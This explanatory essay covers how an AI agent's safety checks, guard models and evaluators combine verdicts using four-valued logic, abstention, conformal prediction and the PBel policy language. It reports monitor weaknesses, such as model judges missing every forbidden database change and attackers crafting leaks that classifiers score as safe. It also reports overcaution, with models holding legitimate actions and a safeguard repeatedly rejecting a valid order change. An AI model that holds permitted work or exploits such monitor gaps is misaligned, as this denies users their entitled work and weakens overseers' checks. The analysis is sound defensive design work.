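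Propagating a failure requires a value for "failed", but all four values in Belnap's logic already have other meanings. The 2014 paper by Tsankov and colleagues uses ⊥ for missing information. In the later analysis of failures, ⊥ means that a query failed, so it can't also mean that a policy doesn't apply. Tsankov describes this as a technical limitation that additional truth values would remove. A developer of agent checks could add a fifth value or, like Crampton and Williams, keep sets of possible verdicts.

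Blocking isn't always the safe response to a failure, either. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that denying access by default, an idea he traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, may no longer be enough for connected cars and planes. Tsankov mentions an attacker who blocks every turnstile in a stadium and traps the people inside. An office agent that blocks every email when a check fails would also block a warning to partners about a security breach, so an attacker who can cause failures could stop the agent from sending any email.

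### Classifiers that decline to answer

A rule usually returns "no opinion" because its conditions don't match, but a classifier can return it because its developer has decided that some cases are too uncertain to classify. Researchers call declining to classify such cases the reject option. The standard analysis is C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose the leak score p is an accurate probability that the email is a leak. Suppose also that a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, perhaps because a person then has to look at the email. The expected loss is p for granting, 1 − p for denying and c for abstaining, so the classifier should abstain whenever c is smaller than both p and 1 − p. With c = 0.2, it abstains when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, the office agent's cut-offs. If a leak were ten times as harmful as a wrongly blocked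 email, the expected loss from granting would be 10p, and the classifier should grant only when p is below 0.02.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier gives a verdict, and selective error is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Classifier abstains between | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| never (single cut-off at 0.5) | 100% | 25% |
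| 0.4 and 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 40% | 10% |

Language models show a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%, but they answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. o4-mini got 75% of all the questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The models differ in other ways too, but most of o4-mini's extra attempts evidently produced wrong answers.

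Abstaining helps only if the scores are reliable. An attacker will look for an email that is a leak but gets a confident score of 0.1 from the classifier, and no band around 0.5 will catch it.

### Prediction sets

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which gives a classifier's uncertainty a more precise meaning. The classifier outputs a set of labels designed to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

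Suppose the developer has 99 past emails that people have labelled safe or unsafe and that played no part in training. For each one, the developer computes the classifier's error, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. The 90th smallest of these errors becomes the threshold. For a new email, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no higher than the threshold. If the new email comes from the same source as the old ones, the error for its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label.

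If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 0.3. A leak score of 0.1 gives {safe}, and a score of 0.5 gives {safe, unsafe}.

The set {safe, unsafe} should be translated as no opinion, not conflict, even though it contains both labels. It means that the classifier couldn't rule out either label, whereas a conflict in Belnap's logic requires evidence for both. A classifier with no information can output both labels every time, and the set will always include the correct one. If the office agent recorded that output as a conflict, pooling would turn every email into a conflict, including request A.

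With only two labels, ruling out "unsafe" is evidence for sending the email, and ruling out "safe" is evidence against. This gives the correct translation:

| Prediction set | Bits (for, against) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| {safe} | (1,0) | grant |
| {unsafe} | (0,1) | deny |
| {safe, unsafe} | (0,0) | no opinion |
| empty | (1,1) | conflict |

Pooling two verdicts now means keeping the labels that appear in both sets. If one classifier returns {safe} and another returns {unsafe}, no label is left, so the verdicts conflict. But pooling reduces reliability. If each set misses the correct label at most 10% of the time, their overlap can miss it up to 20% of the time.

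A single classifier can return an empty set when it is merely undecided. If it did well on the 99 emails, the threshold might be 0.4, and the set would keep only labels with a probability of at least 0.6. A leak score of 0.5 would then give an empty set. A developer should record that as no opinion and use conflict only for sets that became empty when the program combined them.

The 90% is also an average over all emails. If 95 out of 100 emails are safe, a method could include the correct label 95% of the time and still miss every unsafe email. Developers can avoid this by computing separate thresholds from the safe and the unsafe examples. But the guarantee assumes that new emails resemble the old ones, and an attacker has an incentive to write one that doesn't.

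### Abstention as a vote

In voting theory, Felsenthal and Machover's *Ternary Voting Games* (1997) treats abstention as a third option between yes and no. Freixas and Zwicker's *Weighted Voting, Abstention, and Multiple Levels of Approval* (2003) extends this to any number of ordered levels of support. The basic requirement is that a voter who moves up a level, from no to abstention or from abstention to yes, can never turn a winning proposal into a losing one.

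Abstention can matter a lot in such systems. In the UN Security Council, most resolutions need nine yes votes out of fifteen, and a no from any of the five permanent members defeats them. A permanent member that abstains doesn't block the resolution, but it doesn't add a yes vote either.

Belnap's truth order also places no opinion between deny and grant, but the two accounts combine verdicts differently. If yes counts as +1, abstention as 0 and no as −1, request A scores 2. Requests B and C both score 0 because C's grant and denial cancel out, so the total doesn't show the disagreement that pooling would preserve.

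Some voting rules also let abstentions count against a proposal. If an email needs a yes from more than half of all four checks, request A fails because it gets only two. Adding more payment checks would make it harder to send any email. Counting abstentions this way makes sense for a committee whose members have all considered the proposal, but not for checks that don't apply to it.

An unsure classifier falls somewhere between the two accounts. A score of 0.5 is a midpoint, but it isn't always an absence of evidence. If one email in a hundred is a leak and the score is an accurate probability, a score of 0.5 means that something about this email has raised the odds of a leak from 1:99 to even. A developer who wants no opinion to mean "no evidence either way" should centre the silent band on the usual rate of leaks, not on 0.5. With the original band, no opinion only means that the classifier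 isn't sure enough to decide, and a person who reviews the email should be able to see the score.

### Permitted, or just not forbidden?

Even when every check has run correctly and none has an opinion, someone may argue that the email is allowed because nothing forbids it. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if an authority has also considered it and decided to allow it.

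The two bits of a verdict distinguish these. An email is weakly permitted if there is no evidence against it, so its verdict is (1,0) or (0,0). It is strongly permitted only if the verdict is (1,0). Request A is permitted in both senses, request B only in the weak sense, and request C in neither, because the confidentiality rule forbids it. In XACML, a deny-biased component allows only strongly permitted requests, while a permit-biased one allows weakly permitted requests and also those whose evaluation fails.

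Weak permission carries little information about an action that the rule writers never imagined, and agents can find many such actions. It is more reasonable in a restricted area whose contents somebody has already judged harmless. Tsankov and colleagues give the example of a shared research computer that, when no policy applies to a request, grants it for public project folders and denies it everywhere else.

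## What should "conflicting opinions" mean?

Request C produces a conflict because its recipient is a partner and its file is confidential. The two bits show evidence on each side, but not how the disagreement arose. A developer needs to know the cause because different causes require different remedies.

| Source of the conflict | Example from the office agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two authorities want different things | Sales wants partners to get the files they ask for, and the legal department wants confidential files to stay inside | a decision about whose rule prevails |
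| Two checks estimate the same fact differently | Two leak classifiers score one email 0.1 and 0.9 | more evidence about the email |
| A general rule meets an exception | Staff may email files to partners, but not confidential ones | a priority for the exception |
| A program recorded silence as an objection | The payment rule returns a denial on an email | a repair of the coding |

Bruns and Huth point out that disagreement between parts of a policy may or may not be a real problem. A policy can internally settle a conflict that its author expected, but the combined verdict should keep an unexpected conflict visible so that someone can find the cause. What the agent does in the meantime is a separate decision.

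### The two libraries

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because every step leading to it looks cautious. Bruns and Huth illustrate it with an example from a 2003 paper by Halpern and Weissman. A city wants to combine the policies of its two libraries into one. A member of the public asks to use the coatroom. The first library has a coatroom and grants the request. The second has none, so its policy returns no opinion.

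Suppose each library follows the principle "when in doubt, deny" and turns any inconclusive verdict into a denial before it reports to the city. The second library reports a denial. The city pools this denial with the other library's grant and gets a conflict. Since the city also denies when in doubt, it refuses the request. The public can't use the coatroom, although the only library that has one was willing to let them in.

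The mistake is in the order of the steps. Write d for the default that turns no opinion and conflict into deny. Applying it early gives

d(d(grant) ⊕ d(no opinion)) = d(grant ⊕ deny) = d(conflict) = deny,

while pooling first gives

d(grant ⊕ no opinion) = d(grant) = grant.

Bruns and Huth add that a permissive default has the same problem in reverse. Suppose the first library forbids food in its coatroom and the second again has no opinion. If each library treats doubt as a grant, the second library's answer becomes a grant. The city combines it with the first library's denial, gets a conflict, and allows the food. It has overridden a prohibition that nobody opposed, which is the more dangerous error for safety checks.

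The same thing happens to the office agent if a different team writes each check and every team denies when in doubt. On request A, the partner rule and the leak classifier still grant, but the confidentiality rule and the payment rule now deny. The pooled verdict is a conflict, so an agent that blocks conflicts will stop a harmless email. Request C gets the same verdict, so a reviewer can't tell from the verdicts which email is disputed and which is harmless.

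The fix is to have each check report only its own evidence and to apply the default once, after pooling. Some commercial checks return only yes or no, and the developer can't change them. A small wrapper can change their answer to "no opinion" whenever the action is outside the check's scope.

Failures can cause false conflicts too. Bruns and Huth try treating XACML's Indeterminate as a conflict, but they think it more likely that it should count as a conflict in some cases and as no opinion in others. A crashed check has given neither an approval nor an objection, so a program that records the crash as a conflict wrongly treats the check as having given both.

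### Rules and exceptions

In another of Bruns and Huth's examples, a hospital lets physicians prescribe any medicine but doesn't let surgeons prescribe cough medicine. A surgeon is a kind of physician, so both rules apply when a surgeon prescribes cough medicine, and pooling them gives a conflict. Pooling lost the information that the policy's author meant the second rule to limit the first, so the conflict doesn't reflect a disagreement. If the most specific rule takes priority, the verdict is a denial. This method requires every role to have a single chain of more general roles above it. Otherwise two rules from different branches could apply, with neither more specific than the other.

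Request C has that difficulty. The partner rule covers any file sent to a partner, and the confidentiality rule covers any confidential file, whoever receives it. The company may have meant that confidential files should never leave the company, or that partners, who have signed non-disclosure agreements, can receive them. The two checks return the same verdicts either way, so a program can't work out from them which rule takes priority, and someone at the company has to write it down.

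Evidence can also work as an exception to an alarm. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests this with 106 workplace scenarios, each of which stops just before an agent would act. A language model is given the request, the proposed action and the evidence, and must either allow the action or hold it. In 33 of the scenarios, other evidence clears a warning sign. Across 30 model configurations, the majority answer of five trials was correct in 76.8% of these cases, compared with 99.5% in a set of routine cases.

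In almost all the errors, the models held actions they should have allowed. Over the whole benchmark, they held 28.1% of such actions and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held. In one scenario, all 30 configurations held an agent's proposal to raise a customer's credit limit, even though the bank had completed and signed its fairness checks. When a model can give only two answers, it tends to give the alarm more weight than the evidence that resolves it.

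Part of that result may come from how Serdar and Mertayak built the test. They did not match the permitted and forbidden scenarios for difficulty, and the majority view of three human raters differed from the official answer in about one case in eight. The test software also added a warning to 17 scenarios because words in their text matched a list of risk terms. In two of these, including the credit-limit case, the matching words were "eval" and "score", which appeared in references to the signed audit tools, so the evidence that cleared the action also triggered a warning against it. Without the 17 scenarios, the share of wrongly held actions falls to 19.4%.

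### Different facts or different aims

A developer can distinguish a conflict between authorities from a conflict between estimates by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if both had all the facts. If two leak classifiers score an email 0.1 and 0.9, their scores should converge once both can process the attachment. The sales and legal departments could still want different things after reading the whole attachment.

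*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions among people and language models that label AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Some labellers misunderstand the task, which calls for better instructions and quality control. Some read a vague policy differently, which calls for clearer wording. Others hold different values, so developers must deliberate about how to accommodate them.

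Oesterling and colleagues looked for these causes in 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. They trained a small model for each rater to predict that person's labels from a few readable rules, then compared the rules across raters.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge only the AI's reply. Others disagreed about replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the AI answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

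A majority vote would give each conversation one label and hide all of this. Pooling at least records the disagreement, but finding its cause takes further work. The causes also overlap. As Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. If the office agent's rules don't say whether a contractor counts as "outside the company", a better classifier won't settle this, and someone with authority has to decide.

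More evidence helps only when the checks estimate the same fact. A developer could also give more weight to the more accurate check, but that requires probabilities, which two bits can't represent.

### One model, asked for both sides

A single score can hide a conflict. The leak classifier gave 0.5 to both request B and request C. It may have found no evidence either way in request B, while in request C the known partner may have lowered the score and the confidential text raised it. Asking separately for evidence that the email is safe to send and evidence that it is a leak could distinguish these cases.

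*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a working version of Belnap's computer. The program gives a language model two prompts for each basic statement. One asks the model to verify the statement and to end with "verified" or "cannot verify". The other asks it to refute the statement and to end with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The program repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. It records timeouts and unreadable answers as a third value, so that they can't be mistaken for no opinion. No such failures occurred in the experiment.

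Allen and colleagues tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the answers were correct. They used three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and a smaller model from each family, with three styles of prompt. These models are now well behind the best ones. This is how often each of the four values arose.

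| Questions | Models | Verified only (grant) | Refuted only (deny) | Neither (no opinion) | Both (conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 21.1% | 37.8% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| GPQA | small | 19.2% | 31.2% | 19.7% | 29.9% |
| SimpleQA | large | 22.8% | 35.7% | 10.6% | 31.0% |
| SimpleQA | small | 23.3% | 26.6% | 20.0% | 30.1% |

In about three cases out of ten, the same model both verified and refuted the same answer. For comparison, Allen and colleagues also asked each model whether the answer was true or false. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The two-question method scored 0.062 higher on average, but it gave a definite verdict on only 54% of the pairs and used roughly twice as many words of model input and output. The comparison favours the two-question method, because its score leaves out the pairs on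 which it reached no verdict, which may have been the hardest, while the single-question method had to answer every pair.

The rate of conflict depended heavily on the model. On SimpleQA with one prompt style, GPT models returned a conflict 59.0% of the time and almost never returned no opinion. Claude models returned a conflict 19.6% of the time and no opinion 30.4% of the time. Allen and colleagues interpret the conflicts as contradictions in what a model has learned. But a model that tends to give whatever answer a prompt asks for would also verify and refute the same statement, so some of the conflicts may come from the prompts.

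The wording of the prompts also affects whether the program records a conflict or no opinion. When the model was prompted to judge whether America was discovered in 1492, it mentioned the European voyages that support the date and the earlier arrivals that count against it. But its answers were "cannot verify" and "cannot refute", so the program recorded no opinion. The prompts required proof, and a safety check that should report conflicts needs to request evidence instead.

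Small changes in wording can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one small language model to classify 2.46 million AI responses, for instance as a refusal or as compliance. The model labeled each response using three versions of the prompt, and all three labels matched for 75.1% of the responses. A conflict that disappears when the developer rephrases the question provides little evidence about the action.

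Allen and colleagues also tested their program on a medical knowledge base. They entered 228 statements about drugs, including rules they knew were wrong, such as that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) aren't addictive. The program drew 712 further conclusions and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts, including the conclusions that 25 different opioids aren't addictive. The contradictions didn't spread to the other conclusions, which remained usable. The errors were planted, so the test doesn't show how many real errors the method would find.

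### How often guard models disagree

A guard model is a classifier trained to flag unsafe text. Researchers usually measure the agreement between two guards with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If the guards agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two guards that each flag 15% of responses would agree on 74.5% by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 87%. Most of that agreement is on responses that neither guard flags. Of the responses that at least one guard flags, both flag only about 40%.

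*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three guards on the answers that five language models gave to harmful questions. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma agreed less with the other two, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. The three guards flagged answers at similar rates overall, but their rates differed for particular harms.

| Share of answers flagged | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
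|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma tests for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text. None of these clearly covers fraud, which probably explains why it flagged almost no fraud. Its "safe" on a fraud question therefore amounts to no opinion. If a program records that "safe" as a grant and combines it with a flag from WildGuard, the result is a false conflict. Indira Saravanan and Fraser instead counted an answer as unsafe when two of the three guards flagged it. Under that rule, a guard that doesn't cover fraud in effect votes "safe" on every fraud question.

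A guard's "safe" can also become less informative on a new kind of task. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents, it flagged 54% of the attacks and 10% of harmless cases. A "safe" was therefore about six times as likely for a harmless case as for a violation on the first set, but only about twice as likely on the second. A developer using Llama Guard to detect planted instructions should treat its "safe" as close to no opinion.

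Some guards disagree because they test for different things. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a general-purpose Qwen model on 5,040 responses. Qwen flagged general explanations of lock-picking, which Llama Guard passed because they weren't direct instructions for an attack. Llama Guard flagged some refusals to help make a gun untraceable, apparently because they mentioned the topic. More evidence about the response wouldn't settle either disagreement. The developer has to decide whether the check should flag any response that discusses a harmful topic or only those that help someone do harm.

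Overall scores don't reveal such differences. In *OSGuard* (2026), GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the actions of computer-using agents as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Their F1 scores were almost equal (0.62 and 0.60), but GPT 5.1 caught many unsafe actions and missed many unrelated ones, while Claude's errors were spread more evenly. How often guards agree doesn't show which of them is right either, as *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) notes about its own three judges, so researchers need an independent standard to determine that.

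### Four evaluators of the same agents

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, provides such a standard for agents that can change a database. The agents handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers in tau2-bench, a benchmark with a written policy for each business. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, four combinations of safeguards and three repetitions, which gave 2,160 conversations. Four evaluators then judged each one:

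- Native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- The model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of tool calls.
- The policy-aware judge is the same model with the company's policy added to the prompt.
- The boundary evaluator is a fixed rule that compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

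All four judge an action after it happens, whereas the office agent's checks judge it beforehand, but both have only partial information. The model judge agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. The boundary evaluator agreed with native scoring on 76.1% and with the judge on 78.2%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read the same conversation twice.

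Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. In 53 of these, they found the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 11 of the 53, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify.

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) |
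|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 40 | 11 |
| Model judge | 8 | 0 |
| Policy-aware judge | 9 | 0 |
| Boundary evaluator | 24 | 11 |

The model judges missed all 11 forbidden changes. When they were given the full conversation instead of a shortened one, the judge without the policy caught one. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught five without the policy and all 11 with it, but with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered entirely correct.

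The boundary evaluator did well on forbidden changes without using a model, but it relied on the answer key for whether each task called for a change. A company would have to specify this itself for every type of request. The evaluator also can't detect when a needed change was carried out wrongly. Such changes account for 25 of the 29 wrong decisions it missed.

Whether the judge and native scoring conflict depends mostly on how much weight a pass from the judge deserves. Native scoring failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 929 of them, or 92.3%. Of the 1,153 that native scoring passed, the judge passed 98.5%, all but 17. A pass from the judge is almost as likely when the outcome is wrong as when it is right, so it should count as no opinion. A fail is about five times as likely when the outcome is wrong, so it can count as a denial. With this coding, conflicts drop from 946 to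 17. Native scoring isn't perfect, and a company without an answer key would need a sample of labelled conversations to do this calculation.

One of the safeguards in the experiment also treated missing information as an objection. It checked the evidence before each database change, but it received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950. The safeguard rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the status, and the conversation ended without the change. The safeguard should have reported a missing input instead of rejecting the change.

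The human labellers disagreed too, even though they had the same policy and the same records. They agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with a kappa of 0.69. But they at first agreed in only 65% of the conversations on whether it had followed the policy. The instructions didn't say whether an agent complies if it makes mistakes and then corrects them, so the labellers met and decided that it does, as long as the final result complies. After they judged the conversations again separately, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. They had to settle the remaining cases one at a time, with a written reason for each.

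## How does a four-valued policy language compose checks?

*A simple and expressive semantic framework for policy composition in access control* (Bruns, Dantas and Huth, 2007) treats a policy, such as a rule on whether partners may receive confidential files, as a function that takes a request and returns grant, deny, conflict or no opinion. Operators on these four values combine small policies into larger ones. Combining verdicts and resolving conflicts are separate steps, so a developer can change how conflicts are resolved without changing the rest of the policy. Bruns and Huth later developed the idea into a language called PBel (pronounced "pebble").

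### The core of PBel

The smallest PBel policy has the form "b if c", where b is grant or deny and c is a condition on the request. It returns b when the condition holds and no opinion otherwise. For example, "grant if the recipient is a partner" returns no opinion when the recipient is not a partner, so it never denies a request.

The core language adds only four more constructions.

| Policy | Verdict on a request |
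|---|---|
| b if c | b when c holds, otherwise no opinion |
| ⊤ | always conflict |
| ¬p | the verdict of p, with grant and deny swapped |
| p ∧ q | the truth meet of the two verdicts |
| p ⊃ q | the verdict of q if p returns grant or conflict, otherwise grant |

A condition can be anything that is either true or false of a request, such as "the address is on this list" or "the leak score is below 0.2". PBel doesn't depend on how the surrounding software determines whether a condition is true. But a condition has no third value for "the file server didn't respond", so the developer has to handle failures separately, for instance by evaluating the policy once for each answer the server could have given.

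The implication ⊃ can turn no opinion into a grant, which makes it useful for expressing "not". The policy (t if c) ⊃ ⊥ returns no opinion when c holds and grant when it doesn't, so it means "grant if not c". This is safe because a basic policy returns no opinion only when its condition is false. But if a classifier returns no opinion because it is uncertain, the same formula would return grant.

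### Operators built from the core

Bruns and Huth define everything else in terms of the core. Pooling, for example, is

p ⊕ q = (p ∧ ⊤) ∨ (q ∧ ⊤) ∨ (p ∧ q).

To check this, write p as (p₁, p₂) and q as (q₁, q₂). The three parts are then (p₁, 1), (q₁, 1) and (p₁ AND q₁, p₂ OR q₂). Joining them with ∨ applies OR to the first bits, which gives p₁ OR q₁, and AND to the second bits, which gives p₂ OR q₂. Policy writers can use ⊕ without seeing this expansion.

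The most useful derived operators work like exception handlers in a programming language.

| Operator | Verdict |
|---|---|
| p[v ↦ q] | the verdict of q if p returns v, otherwise the verdict of p |
| p > q | short for p[⊥ ↦ q], so q decides only when p has no opinion |
| p↓ | the verdict of p, with no opinion and conflict both turned into deny |
| p↑ | the verdict of p, with no opinion and conflict both turned into grant |
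| p if c | the verdict of p when c holds, otherwise no opinion |

Bruns and Huth define priority composition, p > q, as p ⊕ (−(p ⊕ ¬p) ⊗ q). The term p ⊕ ¬p is no opinion when p returns no opinion and conflict otherwise. Conflation (−) swaps these two values. Agreement (⊗) with conflict leaves q unchanged, and agreement with no opinion gives no opinion, so q affects the result only when p returns no opinion.

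A handler can also replace grants. The policy p[t ↦ ⊥] keeps p's denials but turns its grants into "no opinion". This suits a guard model whose "safe" verdict carries little information.

It also repairs an example in *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2009). In the example, a company's central security officer sets rules for all departments. These rules should be able to block a request but not authorise one, which is up to the departments. Ni and colleagues combine the departments' verdicts with permit-overrides, then join the result to the central rules with deny-overrides. But under that formula, a central rule that returns "permit" does authorise the request if no department gives a verdict. Putting [t ↦ ⊥] on each central rule turns its "permit" into no opinion, so it can no longer authorise the request.

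Handlers can interfere with each other when a developer chains them. The shared research computer of Tsankov and colleagues, which falls back on its rule for public folders when no policy applies, also pools the verdicts of the project leaders. If the leaders disagree, it should grant a request only if the person asking is a project leader. This gives

Leaders[⊤ ↦ IsLeader][⊥ ↦ IsPublic].

Suppose the leaders disagree about Fred's request for a public file, and the system doesn't know whether Fred is a leader. The first handler replaces the conflict with no opinion. The second handler then treats this as if the leaders had not answered and gives Fred access. If the handlers were in the opposite order, the result would be no opinion, because nothing comes after the question about Fred's role.

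### The office agent in PBel

The office agent's four checks take one line each:

- Partner = t if the recipient is a listed partner
- Conf = f if the file is marked confidential
- Pay = PaymentPolicy if the action is a payment
- Leak = (t if the score is below 0.2) ⊕ (f if the score is above 0.8)

PaymentPolicy stands for whatever rules the company has for payments. Since an email is not a payment, Pay returns no opinion on it. The pooled policy is

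Pool = Partner ⊕ Conf ⊕ Pay ⊕ Leak.

The next table applies the common combination rules to the three emails and to a variant of request A. In the variant, the leak score is 0.9, so the partner rule grants and the classifier denies.

| Rule | Formula | A | A with score 0.9 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must grant | Partner ∧ Conf ∧ Pay ∧ Leak | no opinion | deny | no opinion | deny |
| Pooling | Pool | grant | conflict | no opinion | conflict |
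| Deny-overrides | Pool[⊤ ↦ f] | grant | deny | no opinion | deny |
| Permit-overrides | Pool[⊤ ↦ t] | grant | grant | no opinion | grant |
| First applicable, partner rule first | Partner > Conf > Pay > Leak | grant | grant | no opinion | grant |
| First applicable, confidentiality rule first | Conf > Partner > Pay > Leak | grant | grant | no opinion | deny |
| Exception for confidential files | Conf > (Partner ⊕ Pay ⊕ Leak) | grant | conflict | no opinion | deny |
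| Absolute right and absolute prohibition | (Partner ⊕ Conf) > (Pay ⊕ Leak) | grant | grant | no opinion | conflict |
| Two out of three | majority of Partner, Conf and Leak | grant | no opinion | no opinion | no opinion |
| Deny when in doubt | Pool↓ | grant | deny | deny | deny |
| Grant when in doubt | Pool↑ | grant | grant | grant | grant |

No check has any evidence about request B, so every formula returns no opinion except the two wrappers, whose purpose is to remove that verdict. Although deny-overrides and "deny when in doubt" sound alike, deny-overrides returns no opinion on B, while "deny when in doubt" denies it.

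On request C, the formulas return all four verdicts from the same checks and the same check results. Permit-overrides lets a confidential file go to a partner, and deny-overrides doesn't. The two first-applicable rules differ only in the order of their four checks, yet one allows the file to be sent and the other blocks it, because changing the order can change the result with > but not with ∧ or ⊕.

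The variant of request A shows the drawback of putting the classifier last. Both first-applicable rules send the email at a score of 0.9, because the partner rule has already granted it and the classifier's denial has no effect. A designer may accept this because a program that follows a priority list can stop at the first check that returns a verdict, so a fast rule can save a call to a slow model. Firewalls commonly work this way, and Bruns and Huth encode one university's firewall as a chain of six rules joined by >. A program that follows deny-overrides can stop early only when it meets a denial, and must run every check before it can grant.

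The names of these rules are less reliable than the formulas. Tsankov and colleagues call plain ∧ "deny-override". It gives the same result as (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ f] when each check returns either grant or deny. But if one check grants and the other returns no opinion, ∧ returns no opinion, while the longer formula grants. Bruns and Huth, comparing PBel with XACML, label (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ f] "permit-overrides". This must be a slip, since the formula denies whenever the two policies conflict.

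### Exceptions, absolute rules and referrals

If confidential files must never leave the company, the exception in the table expresses that rule. Conf comes first, and the other checks matter only for unmarked files.

If partners who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may receive confidential files, the obvious formula is

(t if the recipient is a partner with an agreement) > Pool.

This grants request C if the partner has signed. But it also grants an email with a leak score of 0.9, because a grant on the left of > stops the classifier from counting. The company probably wanted to relax only the confidentiality rule. It can do so by narrowing that rule's condition:

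Conf′ = f if the file is confidential and the recipient has no agreement.

Pooling Conf′ with the other three checks grants request C, and the classifier can still object.

For rights and prohibitions that no other policy may override, Bruns and Huth use the pattern

((t if c₁) ⊕ (f if c₂)) > p,

where c₁ describes the requests that everyone must allow and c₂ the requests that everyone must refuse. A request that meets both conditions gets a conflict. Since a conflict isn't silence, p can't settle it. In the table, this happens to request C when the company declares both partner mail an absolute right and confidentiality an absolute prohibition. Someone then has to weaken one of the two declarations.

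A developer can also keep the grants and denials of one policy, p, and hand its undecided cases to another, q. Bruns and Huth write this as p[⊥ ↦ q][⊤ ↦ q]. If p is the office's pooled policy and q is head office's, head office can grant both B and C, whereas pooling the two policies would leave the conflict on C in place. The choice between handing cases over and pooling depends on whether head office has the authority to overrule the confidentiality rule or is only another source of evidence.

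PBel also lets a policy treat one kind of request as another. In Bruns and Huth's example, anyone who may write a document may also read it. For an agent, the same feature could apply the checks for `send_email` to a second tool that forwards messages. Otherwise the rules for the first tool would return no opinion on the second, and the agent could use the second tool to send the same file unchecked. The feature is convenient but doesn't make the language more expressive, because a program can translate any policy that uses it into the core language.

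### Majority votes

Pooling doesn't count votes, but PBel can express a majority of three checks:

(p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) ∨ (q ∧ r).

A pair has evidence in favor only if both of its checks do, so the whole formula has evidence in favor only if at least two checks do. A pair has evidence against if either of its checks does, but ∨ keeps that evidence only if every pair has it, so the formula has evidence against only if at least two checks do.

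If one check grants and the other two are silent, the three pairs are

(grant ∧ no opinion) ∨ (grant ∧ no opinion) ∨ (no opinion ∧ no opinion) = no opinion.

One grant is therefore not a majority, even if no check votes against. If request A's leak score rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the classifier returns no opinion and the majority verdict changes from grant to no opinion, while pooling still gives a grant. Request C gets one vote for and one against, so neither side has two, and the result is again no opinion. The majority formula gives B and C the same verdict, so someone who sees only the result can't tell that two checks disagreed about C.

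This formula requires two votes out of three, even when some checks don't vote. Ni and colleagues call the corresponding rule for committees an absolute majority. Under a simple majority, by contrast, the option with more votes wins, so one grant and two silences would produce a grant.

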